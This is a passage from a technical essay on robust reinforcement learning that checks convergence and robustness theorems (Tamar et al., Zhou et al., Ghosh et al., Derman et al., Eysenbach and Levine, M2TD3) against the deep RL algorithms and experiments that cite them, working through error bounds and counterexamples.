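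Their total variation theorem holds for any planning method that solves the estimated problem accurately enough. For the cart and pole grid of a hundred million cells, with two actions, a million samples per state-action pair and δ = 0.05, the planner's policy must come within a few billionths of the estimated problem's optimum, up to a constant. About 2,900 sweeps of robust value iteration would achieve that. But the grid would also require 2 × 10¹⁴ samples, which would take a simulator running a million steps per second more than six years. Deep RL avoids the table but loses that accuracy.

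### How errors grow

Suppose an approximate value function v is within e of v\* in every state, and let π be the policy that takes the best action according to v. Write T_π for the robust Bellman operator with the actions fixed by π. This operator is also a contraction, and its fixed point v_π lists the worst-case returns of π. Because π takes the best action according to v, T_πv equals Tv. Let ‖·‖ stand for the largest difference in any state, and let D = ‖v\* − v_π‖ be the loss. Then

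$$D\ \le\ \|Tv^*-Tv\|+\|T_\pi v-T_\pi v_\pi\|\ \le\ \gamma e+\gamma\,(e+D)$$

and solving for D gives

$$D\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99 this is the factor of 198 from the previous section.

A learning program doesn't begin with a v of known accuracy. It applies the operator again and again, and each time the approximator misses its target by a little. If every application adds an error of at most e, the distance to v\* after k steps obeys

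$$E_{k+1}\ \le\ \gamma E_k+e$$

which settles at e/(1 − γ) or below. Using this as the value error in the first bound gives a loss of at most

$$\frac{2\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which is 19,800e at γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is empty once e exceeds about 0.005. On values that run up to 100, that is an accuracy of one part in 20,000. A shorter horizon is far more forgiving: at γ = 0.9 the factor is 180, and one part in 180 will do.

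Nobody can improve the factor of 2γ/(1 − γ) for all problems. Consider two states, A and B. In B every step earns 1, so B is worth 100. In A the controller can either move to B and earn 1 on the way, or stay and earn 0.802. Both states are therefore worth 100. Now suppose the approximation puts A at 100.1 and B at 99.9. Moving then looks worth

$$1+0.99\times 99.9=99.901$$

and staying looks worth

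$$0.802+0.99\times 100.1=99.901$$

This is a tie, and a policy that breaks it in favour of A stays there for ever and earns 80.2. An error of 0.1 in the values therefore reduces the return by 19.8. The example has only one model, so this amplification doesn't depend on robustness, and robust methods inherit it from ordinary RL.

### Average error and largest error

In these bounds, e is the largest error in any state. Training reduces a different error, usually the average squared error over the states in the data. Suppose the critic is off by 50 in one of 10,000 visited states, where the pole is about to fall, and exact everywhere else. The average absolute error is 0.005, and the training curve would look excellent. But the largest error is 50, for which the first bound allows a loss of 9,900, even though the largest possible loss is 100.

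An adversary makes this worse because it steers towards states where the policy earns little reward. A competent policy seldom visits those states in the nominal simulator, so the critic has the least training data there. If the policy reaches the near-falls on one step in a hundred under some model in the uncertainty set, the critic's average error under that model is 0.5, a hundred times the error measured in training.

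A theorem can still work with average errors if it assumes a limit on how many times more often a state occurs under any relevant policy and model than in the training data. Theorists call this a coverage assumption.

### Linear values and the projected operator

The simplest approximation with convergence proofs is linear. The designer picks a few features of the state, such as the angle of the pole and its square, and the program approximates the value by a weighted sum of them. Applying the robust operator T_π to such a sum usually gives a function that is not a weighted sum of the features, so the program replaces it with the closest weighted sum by least squares, weighting each state by how often the nominal process visits it. This replacement is the projection Π, and the combined step ΠT_π is the projected robust Bellman operator.

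T_π shrinks the largest difference between two value functions. Π never increases the average squared difference, but it can increase the largest difference, so their combination may fail to converge.

In ordinary RL, T_π also shrinks the average squared difference if the visiting frequencies come from the policy under evaluation. This fails in robust RL because the frequencies come from the nominal model while T_π uses the worst-case model. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) observe in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* that all robust methods are therefore off-policy, because they learn about one process from data that a different process produced.

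Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, recover the contraction by limiting the uncertainty set. Let P̂ be the nominal model that generates the data. They assume that some β below 1 satisfies

$$\gamma\,P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\ \le\ \beta\,\hat P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))$$

for every model P in the set and every pair of states. For the proof, take two value functions v and w and a state s where T_πv is the larger. Choose the row P that is worst for w. This row may not be the worst for v, so using it for both can only widen the gap, and therefore

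$$|T_\pi v-T_\pi w|(s)\ \le\ \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,|v-w|(s')\ \le\ \beta\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\,|v-w|(s')$$

The right-hand side is β times an average over one nominal step, and such an average never increases the visit-weighted squared difference. T_π therefore multiplies that difference by at most β, and Π doesn't increase it. The iteration converges, and its limit is at most 1/(1 − β) times as far from the true robust values as the best linear fit is.

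The assumption is very strong. Dividing both sides by γ shows that no transition may become more than β/γ times as likely as in the nominal model. At γ = 0.99 that ratio is less than 1.0102, so a probability of 10 per cent can rise to at most about 10.1 per cent. The worst row in the previous section's example raised a probability from 0.1 to 0.2, which the assumption permits only for discount factors below one half.

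Transitions with a nominal probability of zero must also stay at zero. In a deterministic simulator, each state-action pair leads to exactly one next state, so under this assumption the set contains only the nominal model. Making a pole one centimetre longer would slightly change the next state, which violates the assumption.

Even when the condition holds, the error factor 1/(1 − β) is at least 100 at this discount, because the probabilities on each side sum to 1 and so β can't be less than γ. If transitions may become half a per cent more likely, the factor is about 200.

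Tamar and colleagues concede that the assumption may look quite restrictive when the discount factor is close to 1, and they knew of no way to relax it for general features. They show that the iteration can diverge if the assumption fails in a single state, even when the program stores that state's value exactly. However, the inequality need not hold for transitions that end the process. If a fall ends the episode, for example, the adversary may make falls much more likely as long as it respects the limit on all other transitions. They say this helps in stopping problems, such as deciding when to exercise a financial option.

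The other exception is for averagers, approximators that compute each value as a weighted average of values at fixed points, as grid interpolation does. An averager never increases the largest difference between two functions, so the projected operator contracts without the assumption. A neural network isn't an averager, since an update that raises its output by 1 in one state can raise it by more in another.

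Roy and colleagues carry the same assumption over to learning from samples, where the program doesn't know the nominal probabilities. It therefore can't tell when a perturbed row would contain a negative probability, and it uses a slightly larger proxy set. Write b for a measure of the mismatch between the proxy and the true set. If b is positive, their contraction theorem needs

$$\beta^2+\gamma^2b^2<\tfrac12$$

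Because β is at least γ, this forces γ below about 0.71, and a reward ten steps away then has less than 4 per cent of its face value. (If the two sets coincide, β below 1 is enough again.)

They also prove that, for smooth nonlinear approximators, including some neural networks, gradient descent converges to a local minimum of a loss that measures how far the approximation is from solving the projected equation. The loss at a local minimum may still be large, so the result does not bound the distance to the robust optimum.

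### Uncertainty sets designed for approximation

Another approach is to choose an uncertainty set that makes the proof possible. *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this for a complete actor–critic method. In its main theorems, the critic is linear in its features, and the actor chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score.

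The double-sampling set works by drawing several next states for the same state and action and letting the adversary change the odds among them. With two samples worth V₁ and V₂, the worst-case value is

$$\tfrac12(V_1+V_2)-\delta\,|V_1-V_2|$$

where δ is now the radius. The program computes this directly and never searches for a worst row. A radius below (1 − γ)/(2γ) is enough for contraction, which comes to 0.00505 at γ = 0.99. At that limit, the adversary can shift even odds to 50.5 against 49.5. If the two next states are worth 100 and 80, their average falls from 90 to 89.9.

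The alternative uses an integral probability metric, which measures the distance between two rows by the largest difference in average for any function in a chosen family. Zhou and colleagues use the family of linear functions of the critic's features, with coefficients of limited size. The worst-case value is then the nominal average minus δ times the length of the critic's weight vector (without the constant term), so robustness becomes a penalty on large weights.

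Here their proof doesn't need the assumption of Tamar and colleagues, but it still needs a small radius:

$$\delta\ <\ \lambda\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix. This number is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others. It can't exceed 1, because one of the features is the constant 1, so at γ = 0.99 the radius must be below about 0.0101. The formula for the worst case also depends on linearity. In their neural version, Zhou and colleagues add a similar penalty, which by their own account may not match any specific uncertainty set.

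More familiar sets, defined by f-divergences such as total variation, chi-squared and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, can violate the assumption of Tamar and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any f-divergence and any positive radius, some nominal model gives a set that violates it. Their proof uses a transition so rare that multiplying its probability by 1/γ, which is enough to violate the assumption, hardly changes the divergence. At γ = 0.99, this means raising a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.000101, a total variation distance of about one in a million.

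The sharp sampling bounds for tabular value functions therefore concern exactly the uncertainty sets that this proof for linear features can't cover with one fixed radius. A small enough radius may still work for a particular nominal model. An algorithm may also converge when the assumption fails, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

### What the convergence theorems bound

Zhou and colleagues bound the expected shortfall of the final policy by the sum of three errors. The optimisation error shrinks by a constant factor in each round of training, and the statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples per round. The approximation error remains however long training runs, because the features can't represent the true values exactly.

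The speed of the optimisation depends on a coverage constant M. This is the largest ratio between how often the optimal robust policy visits a state, under any model in the set, and how often the process starts there. M is at least 1, and each round multiplies the optimisation error by 1 − (1 − γ)/M. If ε denotes the statistical and approximation errors together, they contribute

$$\left(\frac{2}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\varepsilon$$

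At γ = 0.99 and M = 1 the factor is 20,200, so this bound too is empty once ε exceeds about 0.005.

The approximation part of ε multiplies the error in the best linear fit to a policy's values by at least β/(1 − β), or 99, times the square root of the number of actions. With two actions and the remaining constants equal to 1, the two stages together multiply that error by about 2.8 million. For the bound to fall below the trivial 100, the features would have to fit every policy's values with a root-mean-square error below about 0.000035 on a scale of 0 to 100. The theorem doesn't explain why an algorithm might do well with much worse features.

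This theorem also requires the actor's step size to grow geometrically. With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, each step must be at least 101 times the one before. A standard floating-point number overflows after about 150 such steps, when the optimisation error is still more than a fifth of its initial size. (A very large step just makes the policy greedy, so a programmer could switch to greedy updates at that point.)

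Zhou and colleagues note that practitioners prefer step sizes that don't grow. For a constant step size, they prove a different theorem that bounds the average shortfall over all the policies produced during training. Suppose training produces 99 optimal policies with a worst-case return of 90 and then a last one with a worst-case return of 0. The average shortfall is only 0.9, but anyone who deploys the last policy gets a shortfall of 90. Picking a policy at random preserves the guarantee in expectation, but picking the best one requires computing worst-case returns, which is hard for a large problem. The theorem also requires the starting states to follow the long-run distribution of the optimal robust policy in the nominal model, which nobody knows before solving the problem.

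Both theorems assume that the influence of the starting state on the nominal process decays exponentially under every policy. They require a further coverage constant, which limits how much the features' errors can grow when the distribution of states changes.

A third theorem covers general function classes, but only for the double-sampling set. It again bounds an average over training. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² in the linear final-policy theorem, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many samples instead of four times as many.

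### General function classes

Theorems about a general class of value functions, such as all networks with a given architecture, need another assumption in place of linearity. They usually assume completeness, which means that applying the robust Bellman operator to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Linear functions satisfy this in some problems. For example, Zhou and colleagues prove completeness for double-sampling sets when the nominal model is a linear MDP, one whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features.

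Completeness controls the error of each update but doesn't ensure that the data reach the states that matter, so earlier results added coverage assumptions. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) replaces these assumptions with a limit on the complexity of the learning problem. Its algorithm plays episodes of H steps in the nominal environment, without stored data to start from or the ability to reset the simulator to a chosen state. It keeps the set of all value functions in the class that fit the data so far. In each episode it picks the most optimistic function in the set, follows that function's policy, and removes any functions that the new data contradict.

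Their theorem bounds the regret, which is the total shortfall in worst-case return over K episodes. Up to logarithms, the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{d\,H^2B^2K}+\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$$

so the average shortfall per episode falls like 1/√K. B depends on the shape and radius of the uncertainty set. The complexity d is the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, which roughly counts how often the learner can be surprised. Imagine a sequence of policies, each of which reaches situations where some candidate function is clearly wrong although it was nearly right, on average, under all the earlier policies. The dimension is the length of the longest such sequence. For a table it is of the order of the number of state-action pairs, and for linear models of a suitable kind it is of the order of the number of features.

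The remaining term, ε_dual, comes from how the program handles the adversary. Solving a separate minimisation for each state and action would take too long, so the program learns one extra function that supplies all the solutions. The class of functions it can choose from must contain a good enough candidate. Ghosh and colleagues consider this condition mild because deep or wide networks can approximate any function of the relevant kind, but that assumes the networks can grow without limit. A network of fixed size has some approximation error, and enlarging it increases another term in the bound, which depends on the size of the class.

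These proofs also require that no model in the set allows a next state that is impossible in the nominal model. Without this condition, learning could take exponentially many samples, because the program might never reach the states that determine the worst case. KL and chi-squared sets satisfy the condition automatically, and total variation sets satisfy it under an additional assumption. But around a deterministic simulator, a KL or chi-squared set of any radius contains only the nominal model, so the robust problem is the same as the ordinary one.

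An engineer with a particular network can't verify most of these conditions:

- One counterexample refutes completeness, but confirming it means examining every setting of the weights. A larger network doesn't necessarily help. The class that contains only v\* is complete, because Tv\* = v\*, and adding a single function f breaks completeness if Tf is missing.
- For coverage, simulation can estimate how often one policy visits a region under one model. The assumption concerns a whole range of policies and every model in the set.
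- Computing the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension of a network would require a search over all its weight settings and the policies they produce. There is no practical method for this.

An engineer can measure how well the network fitted its own targets. This gives evidence about the functions the network represented during training, on the states the agent visited.

Even where the conditions hold, the numbers are far from practice. The theorem's output is a random choice among all K policies, and for total variation the number of steps needed for an error of ε is of the order of

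$$\frac{H^5\,\min\{H,\,1/\sigma\}^2\,d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

times a logarithm. Ghosh and colleagues test a neural version on the cart and pole with H = 500. For an error of 50 points out of 500 and a radius of 0.5, the formula gives 50 billion steps, before multiplying by d, the logarithm and an unknown constant. Their agent trains for 500 episodes, or at most 250,000 steps. It also explores by taking random actions, and it has a pair of value networks where the theorem has a list of every function that fits the data.

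## Comparing deep algorithms with the theorems they cite

The neural agent that Ghosh and colleagues tested differs from the algorithm in their theorem at several steps, as is common in deep robust RL. To find out what a theorem implies about a trained network, one has to compare each step of the code with the theorem's assumptions. If they don't match, any confidence in the network has to rest on evidence other than the theorem, though the mismatch doesn't show that the network is fragile.

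### A linear method rebuilt with networks

Zhou and colleagues prove their main theorems for a robust natural actor-critic (RNAC) with linear features, but run their experiments with a neural version, RNAC-PPO. The linear version updates its policy with a natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities rather than the weights. RNAC-PPO instead uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes ordinary gradient steps and removes the incentive to move an action's probability far in one update.

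| Step | Main theorems | Neural version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic | Weighted sum of fixed features | Network with two hidden layers of 64 units |
| Critic training | One transition at a time, with steps shrinking like 1/k | Fit to batches of 2,048 steps, learning rate 0.0003 |
| Policy | Exponential of a linear score | Gaussian with a neural mean, two hidden layers of 64 units |
| Policy update | Natural gradient | Clipped PPO objective |
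| Double-sampling radius at γ = 0.99 | Below 0.00505 | 1/6 |
| Weight penalty | Length of the linear weight vector, without the constant | Length of all network parameters except the last bias |
| Output | Last policy if steps grow, average over training if they don't | Last policy |

Zhou and colleagues use a radius of 1/6, which is too large for the contraction proof to apply at their discount factor of 0.99. With two sampled next states, this radius lets the adversary raise the weight of the worse one from 1/2 to 2/3. A rare next state can then become up to 4/3 times as likely as in the nominal model. The proof requires γ times this ratio to be below 1, so with this radius it works only for discount factors below 0.75. At 0.99, the radius is 33 times the limit for the proof.

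This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a table of values, the robust Bellman operator still contracts at this radius, so the robust problem has a well-defined solution. A linear critic might also converge to something useful, but the paper has no theorem that covers a linear critic at this radius. Its result for general function classes keeps the same limit on the radius, and also assumes a finite list of candidate value functions and an exact best fit from that list in every round.

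The experiments use MuJoCo, a deterministic physics engine, so two draws of the next state are identical. The double-sampling penalty is proportional to the difference between the two states' values, so it is zero and the robust update becomes the ordinary one. As noted earlier, KL and chi-squared sets also give the ordinary update when the simulator is deterministic.

Zhou and colleagues therefore add noise to the actions, drawn uniformly between −0.005 and 0.005. The adversary can reweight this noise, but the effect is small. Suppose the action is a single number and the value changes roughly linearly over the noise range. Two draws then differ by 0.0033 on average, and one sixth of that is 0.00056. The worst case in this set is about as harmful as shifting every action by 0.00056 in the wrong direction, when typical actions range from −1 to 1.

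The robot's test conditions include stiffer leg joints. A stiffer joint will generally send the leg to positions that such small noise can't produce and that are impossible under every model in the uncertainty set. Even the exact robust optimum would therefore have no guarantee for those tests. If RNAC-PPO does well on them, the evidence for that comes from the experiments rather than the uncertainty set.

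The second version of the method works in deterministic simulators because it subtracts a penalty on the critic's weights. For a linear critic, the penalty equals the worst-case drop in the next state's expected value over the set that the integral probability metric defines. For a neural network critic, the penalty can't equal the worst-case drop over any fixed set of transition models. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, changing its incoming weights changes the penalty but not the values, and the worst-case drop depends only on the values.

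The linear formula also has a surprising consequence. The penalty is the same for every state and action, and subtracting a constant from all values doesn't change it, because it ignores the constant feature. Let v solve the ordinary Bellman equation, and suppose the features represent v exactly, with w as the weight vector without the constant. Then

$$v-\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,\lVert w\rVert}{1-\gamma}$$

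solves the robust equation. The best action in each state is therefore the same in both problems. Wherever the formula is exact and the process never ends, the optimal robust policy for this set is simply the optimal policy for the nominal model.

In the neural algorithm as printed, the penalty likewise enters the critic's target as one number, computed from the previous weights and shared by all samples. If a fall ends the episode, this amounts to subtracting a small amount from the reward for every step the robot stays up. At the chosen radius of 0.00001 and a weight norm of 100, that amount is about 0.001 per step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that regularising the parameters may improve the network's training. That could explain a gain in performance, but by a different mechanism from protection against a worst-case model.

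### M2TD3 and the search for the worst simulator

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, who start from a theorem, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) start from the objective in their paper *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness*. They assume a simulator with adjustable physical parameters ω, such as floor friction or torso mass, which lie in a known range Ω and stay fixed during an episode. They say they aim "to guarantee the performance in the corresponding real-world environment" by maximising the expected reward under the worst ω.

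The paper also states that solving the problem "is considered intractable in general", because a network's predicted return can have an irregular shape as a function of ω. The fast exact methods for tables wouldn't help either, because they require a rectangular uncertainty set, and here one friction value affects every state. The paper contains no convergence theorem, and its submission checklist marks the theory questions as not applicable.

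Their algorithm, M2TD3, extends a standard actor-critic method called TD3. It addresses a problem with three levels:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\hat\omega\in\Omega}\ J(\theta,\hat\omega;\phi^*)\qquad\text{where }\phi^*\text{ minimises }L(\phi;\theta)$$

Here θ and φ are the weights of the actor and the critic. The innermost level trains the critic, which takes ω as an extra input, to minimise its error L. The middle level searches for the parameter ω with the lowest predicted return J, and the outer level improves the policy against that parameter.

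Even if M2TD3 found an exact solution, it would still produce a deterministic policy without memory. In the earlier example, where two models swap the roles of the actions, every such policy has a worst-case return of 0, while choosing actions by coin toss guarantees 2.37.

The program doesn't fully solve any of the levels. At each step it makes one gradient update to the critic using 100 stored transitions. At every second step it adjusts the policy weights to increase the critic's predicted return and the parameter ω̂ to decrease it. Both adjustments therefore use the current critic's estimates in place of the true returns. If the critic overestimates the policy's return at high friction, the search for the worst case passes over high friction and the policy doesn't train against it. The error can persist because the program later collects most of its data near the parameters it already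 rates as bad.

M2TD3 makes a second substitution when it computes J. To score a parameter correctly, J should average over states that occur under that parameter, but M2TD3 averages over its stored data, which were collected under many parameters.

Suppose a robot with a heavy torso has a value of 90 in upright states and 20 in stooped ones, and a robot with a light torso has a value of 60 in both. The heavy robot spends 90 per cent of its time stooped, so its correct score is 27, below the light robot's 60. But if 90 per cent of the stored states are upright, the heavy robot's score is 83, and the search picks the light torso as the worst case. Tanabe and colleagues note that this mismatch disappears if the program collects all its data at ω̂. It can't do so from the start, because the critic needs data from the whole range to find the worst parameter.

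As a compromise, they draw ω uniformly for the first 100,000 steps and then near the current candidates. The spread of these later draws shrinks from half the range to a twentieth of it by the middle of training.

The search can also get stuck at a local minimum, a parameter that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. The policy would then become robust around that parameter and might do badly elsewhere. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates and trains against whichever looks worst. It replaces a candidate with a random draw if the candidate comes too close to another one or is the worst in no more than 5 per cent of recent updates. On a pendulum task, five candidates gave a clearly better worst tested score than one. Replacing candidates that were rarely the worst also clearly improved that score, but replacing those that were too close together didn't help. Using five candidates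 makes the search less likely to miss the worst parameter, but it can still do so.

The choice to update the policy and the parameter together has a reason too. Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, an earlier method, trains the policy and the adversary in turns. Tanabe and colleagues show how turns can fail with the function

$$f(x,y)=y^2-x^2+\alpha xy$$

where x tries to maximise f and y tries to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If each player finds its exact best reply in turn, x becomes αy/2 and y becomes −αx/2. With α = 4 and y starting at 1, the players move to x = 2, y = −4, x = −8 and y = 16, and they keep going. Small simultaneous gradient steps converge on this function. But it curves the right way for both players, which nobody can assume of a network.

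There is direct evidence that M2TD3 doesn't always solve its max–min problem. On two tasks with smaller parameter ranges, domain randomization achieved a better worst tested score, although it optimises only for the average score. An exact max–min solution would score at least as well as domain randomization, apart from testing error. Tanabe and colleagues conclude that the max–min training probably produced suboptimal policies there.

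### Theorems that replace robustness with regularisation

A third approach adds a penalty or bonus to the ordinary objective and trains on the nominal model alone, without searching for a worst case. It relies on a theorem that the modified objective equals or bounds the worst-case return. The approach is attractive because many deep RL programs already use such terms.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove an exact equality of this kind, and Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to learning. Let the rewards in each state differ from the nominal ones by a vector of length at most α_r, and the transition probabilities by an array of length at most α_P. For every policy π, the worst-case values are then the fixed point of

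$$(Tv)(s)=(T^{\pi}_{0}v)(s)-\lVert\pi_s\rVert\,\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\,\lVert v\rVert\big)$$

where T₀ is the ordinary Bellman operator for the policy π in the nominal model, and ‖π_s‖ is the length of the list of action probabilities in state s. This length is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two actions, so the penalty favours randomness.

The ball of transition arrays includes some that aren't transition models, because their rows don't sum to 1. In a table with four states, all worth 100, no real change in the transitions can alter the expected value of the next state. Yet with γ = 0.99, α_P = 0.001 and a deterministic policy, the penalty is 0.99 × 0.001 × 200, or about 0.2 per step. The ball also includes the real models near the nominal one, so the formula gives a valid but pessimistic lower bound for them.

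The contraction proof by Derman and colleagues also requires the radius α_P to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.002 for a maze of 25 cells and about one millionth for the cart and pole grid.

A further condition, which they use to prove that larger inputs give larger outputs, is that α_P must not exceed

$$\min_{u,\,w}\ u^{\top}P_0(\cdot\mid s,\cdot)\,w$$

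over all non-negative vectors u and w of length 1. They say that the interpretation of this quantity in their context is unclear. It is in fact the smallest nominal probability of moving from s to any state with any action. (Vectors with a single 1 pick out that entry, and no other choice gives less.) In a maze where a move reaches only the neighbouring cells, the smallest probability is zero, so the condition rules out every positive radius.

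The method may still work. In a five-by-five maze, Derman and colleagues evaluated one policy twice, once with the regularised operator and once by searching directly for the worst case. The values matched, and the regularised computation took 0.02 seconds, while the direct search took 54.8 seconds.

The length ‖v‖ is harder to compute for a network than for a table, because it includes the values of all states, even those that training never visits. Derman and colleagues offer a way to estimate it, but the equality then depends on the quality of that estimate.

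Eysenbach and Levine study maximum-entropy RL, a widely used form of regularisation. At each step, the policy receives a bonus for the entropy of its action probabilities. This entropy is 0 for a deterministic choice and ln 2, about 0.69, for an even choice between two actions. J(π; P, r) denotes the expected total of rewards and bonuses over an episode of T steps.

For uncertain rewards, the bonus corresponds to a worst case over an odd set of rewards. Derman and colleagues show that the adversary may pick any reward that exceeds the nominal one by at least ln(1/π(a | s)). With a finite number of actions, this amount is never negative, so the adversary cannot choose a reward below the nominal one. Eysenbach and Levine give the adversary a budget ε > 0, which lets it choose lower rewards too. The worst-case return is then J − ε, although their theorem states it as J.

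The missing ε has larger consequences in their main theorem, which concerns uncertain transitions. The theorem requires positive rewards, and the policy must train on a "pessimistic" version of them:

$$\bar r=\frac1T\ln r+\mathcal H(s'\mid s,a)$$

where the second term is the entropy of the next state. The set contains every transition model P̃ for which

$$\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t}\ln\sum_{a',\,s'}\frac{P(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde P(s'\mid s_t,a')}\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

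(with integrals in place of the inner sums if states and actions are continuous). The theorem states that

$$\min_{\tilde P}\ J(\pi;\tilde P,r)\ \ge\ T\,e^{\,J(\pi;P,\bar r)}$$

This inequality can't be right as printed. Consider an episode of ten steps with a single state, two actions and a reward of 1 whatever happens, and let the policy toss a fair coin. The left-hand side is 10 + 10 ln 2, or about 16.9, while the right-hand side is 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240. The proof turns the constraint on the adversary into a penalty but drops the constant ε that belongs with it. With the constant restored, the argument gives

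$$\text{worst-case return}\ \ge\ T\,e^{\,J(\pi;P,\bar r)-\varepsilon}$$

In the example, ε must be at least 10 ln 2 for the set to contain the nominal model. At that budget the bound is 10, which equals the return.

The corrected bound is seldom this good. Suppose the single state and constant reward stay the same, but the episode lasts 1,000 steps and the policy takes one of its two actions 90 per cent of the time. The set then needs a budget of at least 693 to contain the nominal model, but the entropy bonuses add up to only 325. As a result, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁵⁷, although the true return is 1,000.

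Most users apply maximum-entropy RL to the reward they care about, not to its pessimistic version. Eysenbach and Levine say that these users are implicitly solving a robust problem for a different reward. If every transition has the same entropy, inverting the formula for the pessimistic reward gives an implied reward proportional to e raised to the power Tr, where T is the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, a step with r = 1 then counts about 22,000 times as much as a step with r = 0.99.

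The theorem also assumes that the next state has finite entropy, which excludes deterministic simulators with continuous states. The set of models depends on the policy, so comparing two policies' bounds doesn't compare the policies on the same models. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs from the usual KL sets, to which maximum-entropy RL may not be robust, and that the pessimistic reward is hard to estimate in general.

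*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of rewards there is a single reward whose maximum-entropy policy is optimal in the worst case over the collection. The proof starts with a robust policy π\* and sets the new reward to log π\*(a | s), so finding this reward still requires robust optimisation.

When training solves the regularised problem only approximately, these results are more useful than theorems about an optimum because they hold for each policy separately. If a trained policy's regularised value is within 5 of the best possible, Derman and colleagues' equality implies that its worst-case value is also within 5 of the best, for the same uncertainty set. This gap is hard to establish, because the training program has only the critic's estimate of the regularised value, and any error in that estimate carries over in full to the worst-case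 value. If α_P is half the contraction limit and γ = 0.99, a value table that satisfies its regularised equation only to within 0.1 can be wrong by as much as 20.

A theorem that gives only a lower bound on the worst-case return guarantees less. A policy that nearly maximises the bound may be far from the best worst-case policy, because the gap between the bound and the true return can differ from policy to policy. The corrected inequality still applies to the trained network itself, and someone who knew the entropy of the transitions could estimate the inequality's right-hand side from ordinary runs in the nominal simulator. Unfortunately, this estimate will usually be close to zero in long episodes.

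### Noisy updates, fixed budgets and the choice of policy

Even when the objective is right, training optimizes it in a limited number of noisy steps. Zhou and colleagues prove that a single update of their linear method can't lower the robust return by more than ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures the error in the estimated action values. At γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.05, this bound allows a drop of up to 5 in one update.

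Their bound on the final policy multiplies the statistical error by at least 20,200 at γ = 0.99. RNAC-PPO uses batches of 2,048 steps, so if the error is one over the square root of the batch size, the bound allows a loss of about 450, far more than any policy can have. Reducing this term to 1 would take about 400 million steps per batch, whereas the whole training run lasts 3 million. Training evidently tolerates noise better than the bound implies, and the bound can't explain why.

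Stopping training at a fixed budget matters more when there is an adversary, because the policy and the adversary may keep changing in response to each other. In M2TD3's training on a simulated running robot, the tested friction value at which the policy performed worst kept switching between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0, as the policy improved at one value and became weakest at another. Stopping a little earlier or later can therefore produce a policy with a different weakness.

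The coin-toss example shows why the average policy can be much better than the last one. Let x be the probability that the policy takes the first action, and p the probability that this action leads to the good state. If both players take small simultaneous gradient steps, x and p circle the solution at one half and slowly drift outwards. The average of x over a full circle is close to one half, which guarantees a return of about 2.37. But training might stop at x = 0.9, where the worst-case return is only 0.47.

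Zhou and colleagues' program returns the last policy, although their theorem for constant step sizes bounds only the average over training. Averaging the networks' weights wouldn't recover that guarantee, which applies to a policy picked at random from those stored during training.

Researchers often choose a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. For their trials on a small wheeled robot, Zhou and colleagues trained every method for 400 epochs and saved the policy with the highest speed. The comparison may be fair because they applied the same rule to every method, but neither of their main theorems covers a policy chosen this way.

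Choosing a checkpoint by its test score creates a different problem, because the reported score is biased upward. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true return of 50 in some test condition, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten scores will be about 65 on average. Choosing the checkpoint with one set of test runs and reporting its score on fresh ones removes this bias, but it still doesn't find the worst model in the uncertainty set.

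A random seed fixes the initial weights and the random draws, so each seed yields a different network. An average over seeds describes what the algorithm tends to produce, but a single trained network could easily be far worse. On one pendulum task, where the maximum score is 1,000, Tanabe and colleagues report that the worst tested scores of ten M2TD3 networks averaged 822, with a standard error of 113. The standard deviation between networks is √10 times the standard error, or about 357.

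### Theory as motivation, and accurate wording

Researchers can reply that the theorem served to motivate the design and that they never meant it to cover the network. Zhou and colleagues describe the linear formula as a guide for their penalty on network weights. Derman and colleagues say that their equivalence gives a "theoretical motivation" for the success of regularised methods. Eysenbach and Levine present their result as a step towards explaining robustness that others had already observed.

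This defence is reasonable, because hardly any successful deep learning method has a proof that covers the trained network, and a theorem about a simpler case can suggest what to try.

Even when a theorem only motivates a deep algorithm, the code should keep the theorem's mechanism. Double sampling does, because its neural version still gives more weight to the worse of two sampled outcomes and so still discourages actions with unpredictable results. M2TD3 keeps its mechanism too, because it trains against parameters to which its critic assigns low values. The weight penalty does worse, since even in the linear theory it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

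The defence works only if the wording distinguishes the theorem from the network, and often it doesn't. In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues state convergence guarantees for RNAC and then report the robust performance of the policy that RNAC learned, although the guarantees apply to a different algorithm from the one they tested. Elsewhere they find that soft actor-critic (SAC), a common maximum-entropy method, copes with changed gravity about as well as their own method, and write that this "verifies the claim that SAC can solve some robust RL problems". A test at a few gravity settings can't verify a theorem about a worst case, and in the same set of experiments SAC lost reward faster than their method when the leg joint became stiffer.

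| Published wording | More accurate wording |
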